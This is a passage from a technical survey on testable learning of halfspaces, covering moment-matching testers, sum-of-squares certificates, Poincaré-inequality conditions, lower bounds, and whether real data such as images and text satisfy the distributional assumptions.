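Rubinfeld and Vasilyan test the moments of the data instead. Their algorithm estimates the average of every product of up to k coordinates and compares it with the Gaussian value. For fixed k, the number of products is polynomial in d. These moments determine the average of (v·x)^k for every direction v, because that average is a weighted sum of them.

A short calculation shows how moments limit the mass of a hyperplane. The polynomial

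q(z) = (1 − z²/3)²

is never negative and equals 1 at zero. The share of the data with v·x = 0 is therefore at most the average of q(v·x). If the moments up to degree 4 are Gaussian, this average is 1 − 2/3 + 3/9 = 2/3, so no hyperplane through the origin can contain more than two thirds of the data.

Checking moments up to degree 4 cannot rule out a hyperplane that contains two thirds of the data. Suppose the coordinates are independent, and each is 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. All moments up to degree 5 then match those of a standard Gaussian, yet the hyperplane x₁ = 0 contains two thirds of the data. Ruling out hyperplanes that contain more than a tenth of the data requires moments up to degree about 310. The required degree grows like 1/ε², where ε is the largest fraction of the data allowed on a hyperplane.

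The original algorithm for Gaussian inputs takes time d^(1/ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, reduce this to d^(1/ε²), which matches the SQ lower bound for ordinary agnostic learning. They look for two polynomials p₁ and p₂ that satisfy

p₁(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p₂(x) at every x

and have nearly the same average under the assumed distribution. If the data have nearly the right moments, the two averages are also close on the data. Either polynomial is then a good approximation to the classifier f, and the learner can fit a polynomial to the labels as before.

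The argument does not require the assumed distribution to be anti-concentrated, so it also covers uniform inputs on the corners of the cube. But the tester must be given the moments of the specific distribution assumed. A tester for Gaussian inputs can reject uniform data from the solid cube, even though that data is log-concave and a learner could do well on it.

### Certificates for every direction

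A sum-of-squares certificate is a different way to check infinitely many directions. It proves that an expression in v is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares of polynomials in v. For the corners of the cube, for example, expanding the fourth power gives

3‖v‖⁴ − E(v·x)⁴ = 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴).

The right side is a sum of squares, so the fourth moment of v·x is at most 3 for every unit vector v. Substituting this bound into the average of q(v·x) proves that no hyperplane through the origin contains more than two thirds of the corners, although the true maximum is one half.

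For a fixed degree, a computer can search for such certificates in polynomial time by semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming. Proving that a certificate exists is harder. Polynomials of higher degree can bound thinner slabs and smaller masses, and for Gaussian inputs the average of such a polynomial depends only on the length of v. The claim then involves only one variable, and every one-variable polynomial that is never negative is a sum of squares. This argument does not work for distributions without rotational symmetry.

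Bakshi and colleagues extend the certificates beyond rotationally symmetric distributions. They treat the direction v and a marker w_i for each sample point as unknowns. Each marker is 0 or 1, and can be 1 only if its point lies in the thin slab around v. The largest possible average of the markers is therefore the largest share of the sample in any such slab, and a sum-of-squares relaxation gives an upper bound on this share.

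When a direction v spreads its weight over many coordinates, their proof uses the fact that the moments of v·x are close to Gaussian ones. When a few coordinates carry much of the weight, the proof first fixes their values and then treats the rest as spread out. A direction can also combine the two cases, with two large coordinates and many tiny ones. They know of no explicit certificate for such directions, but they show indirectly that one must exist.

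The result covers uniform distributions on the solid cube and many other convex bodies, and linear transformations of these distributions. For a fixed slab width, the running time is n^(O(log d)) for n sample points, which is slightly more than polynomial. There is probably no efficient certificate for very thin slabs, because one for slabs of width about 1/√d would also solve a continuous version of learning with errors, which researchers believe to be hard.

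### Accepting a whole family

*Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that first finds a candidate weight vector w and then tests only the properties that the proof requires for that w, so it doesn't have to certify every thin slab. The algorithm reaches error C·OPT + ε in polynomial time and accepts a whole family of distributions without knowing which one the data comes from.

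The algorithm begins, like the one for Massart noise, by finding a point w where a smoothed ramp loss is nearly flat. For w to be close to the best halfspace, the slab |w·x| ≤ γ must contain, for each direction perpendicular to w, enough inputs that lie well away from the origin in that direction. The Paley–Zygmund inequality guarantees this if the second moment inside the slab is about right and the fourth moment isn't too large. A sum-of-squares certificate checks the fourth moment for all perpendicular directions at once.

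The learner must also check that a small angle θ to the best halfspace means a small disagreement. As before, the two halfspaces disagree only where |w·x| ≤ tan θ · |u·x|, with u a unit vector perpendicular to w, so the disagreement is at most

P(|w·x| ≤ tan θ) + tan²θ · E[(u·x)²/(w·x)² · 1{|w·x| > tan θ}].

Because w is known, the first term involves one slab, and the learner can count the points in it. The largest eigenvalue of a single matrix bounds the second term for every u. For Gaussian inputs and small angles, each term is about 0.8θ, so the test gives about 1.6θ, five times the true disagreement of θ/π.

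The certificate for the fourth moment is known to exist if the inputs satisfy a Poincaré inequality,

Var(f(x)) ≤ C_P · E‖∇f(x)‖² for every differentiable f,

with a constant C_P that is not too large. A standard Gaussian has C_P = 1. The inequality fails badly if the data form separate clusters, because f can then change from −1 to 1 in the empty space between them. For two clusters like those described earlier, with standard deviation 0.1 along the line that joins their centres, C_P is above 10¹⁶. The theorem does not promise that the tester accepts such data, however easy they are to classify.

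The accepted family contains well-behaved distributions with a bounded C_P. Gollakota and colleagues say it is unclear whether an efficient testable learner could accept every well-behaved distribution. In 2023 they also did not know whether their family contained all isotropic log-concave distributions. That depended on the 1995 Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture that C_P is at most a universal constant for all these distributions.

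Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) proved the conjecture in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, and credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and ideas. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give an explicit constant of 25 in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*. The tester-learner for adversarial noise therefore accepts all isotropic log-concave inputs. Its version for Massart noise, which reaches OPT + ε, already accepted them because its proof allows the Poincaré constant C_P to grow polynomially with the dimension d.

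The Massart version assumes the noise model without testing it. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* extends testing to the labels, so that a learner's guarantee does not depend on an unverified assumption about the noise.

### Where testing is expensive

For some classes, testable learning takes far more time than learning without a test. A known algorithm learns convex sets under Gaussian inputs in about d^(√d/ε⁴) time, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any testable learner for them needs time exponential in d.

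The reason is that convex sets can fit any labels on the secret list of Gaussian points. In high dimensions, even exponentially many Gaussian points are all corners of their convex hull, so the hull of any subset contains no other points on the list. OPT is therefore zero even if fair coin tosses determine the labels. Yet a learner that has seen only a small part of the list cannot predict the other labels. It also cannot distinguish the list from a true Gaussian, which it has to accept, so it has to accept the list too. Halfspaces avoid this problem because they cannot fit random labels on many more than d points.

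*Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) proves that letting the learner ask for the label of any input it chooses cannot make testable learning much faster than ordinary learning from random examples under the assumed distribution. In the simplest case, the proof answers every query with a random labelling function and gives the testable learner only the examples whose true labels agree with that function. If the true labels are random, the remaining inputs still follow the original distribution, so the testable learner must accept them, and its predictions will be poor. If the true labels have structure, it must either predict well or reject. Its behaviour therefore reveals whether the labels have structure, and an ordinary learner can use that information to find the structure without queries.

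Queries can still change what kind of function the learner outputs. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) compares the data with the assumed distribution only through a limited class of yes-or-no functions. For halfspaces, this gives a testable learner that uses queries and always outputs a halfspace instead of a polynomial.

In the related problem of testing halfspaces, a small departure from an assumption can greatly increase the number of examples needed. The task is to decide whether labels follow some halfspace exactly or differ from every halfspace on a noticeable share of inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, about √d labelled examples are enough, far fewer than learning requires. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number rises to at least order d^(2/3)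 if the variances in different directions may lie anywhere between 1 and 1.01. With d = 1,000,000, this is an increase from about 1,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

They also give a tester that may declare its assumption false and is otherwise correct for every input distribution. It uses about d^(2/3) queries, whereas a tester that must always answer needs about d. But the corresponding problem for monotone functions takes about √d queries under the uniform distribution, and *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tester allowed to declare its assumption false needs at least 2^(d^(1/4)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, if it fixes its queries in advance.

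### Do real data meet the conditions?

These papers prove what a learner can do if its inputs satisfy a condition, but they don't show how well practical data, such as images or text, satisfy that condition. Klivans and Meka mention measurement error in real data as a reason to study noise, but they don't measure that error.

Some violations follow from how people encode data. Most word counts in a document are zero, so the hyperplane where a rare word's count is zero contains almost every document. Similarly, if a ReLU in a trained network outputs zero on 70% of inputs, one hyperplane in the space of learned features contains 70% of the data. Pixel values are whole numbers, so their distribution has no density. Text embeddings scaled to length 1 cannot have heavy tails at that scale, but they can still concentrate in thin slabs.

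Rounding adds too little noise to pixels to justify a useful amount of smoothing. If a pixel's standard deviation is 64 brightness levels, rounding to the nearest level adds an error of about 0.29 levels, or σ = 0.0045 after scaling to unit variance. Then 1/σ² is about 49,000, and a running time with that exponent is useless. A classifier for photographs may well tolerate more noise, and one can measure how its error grows as σ increases. If the classifier belongs to the class in question, its error at a given σ gives an upper bound on opt_σ.

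Projections of real data can disprove a slab bound more easily than they can confirm one. A single crowded slab is enough to disprove it, but a thousand random projections can look Gaussian even when another direction violates the bound, as happens with the cube. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, some hyperplane through the origin contains at least 783 images, or 1.3% of the sample, and the error in estimating slab masses over all directions is of order √(784/60,000), about 0.11. A data set of this size can therefore reveal a slab that holds half the data, but it cannot confirm that every very thin slab is nearly empty.

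It is more practical to measure what share of the inputs fall in the slab around the learned weight vector and how they spread inside it. A learner for halfspaces needs these quantities anyway, and they involve far fewer directions than a condition on the whole distribution. For a neuron, the corresponding check is whether the inputs that activate it vary in every direction. A good result applies only to that data set and representation, because subtracting the mean, removing constant pixels or using features from a different layer can change it.
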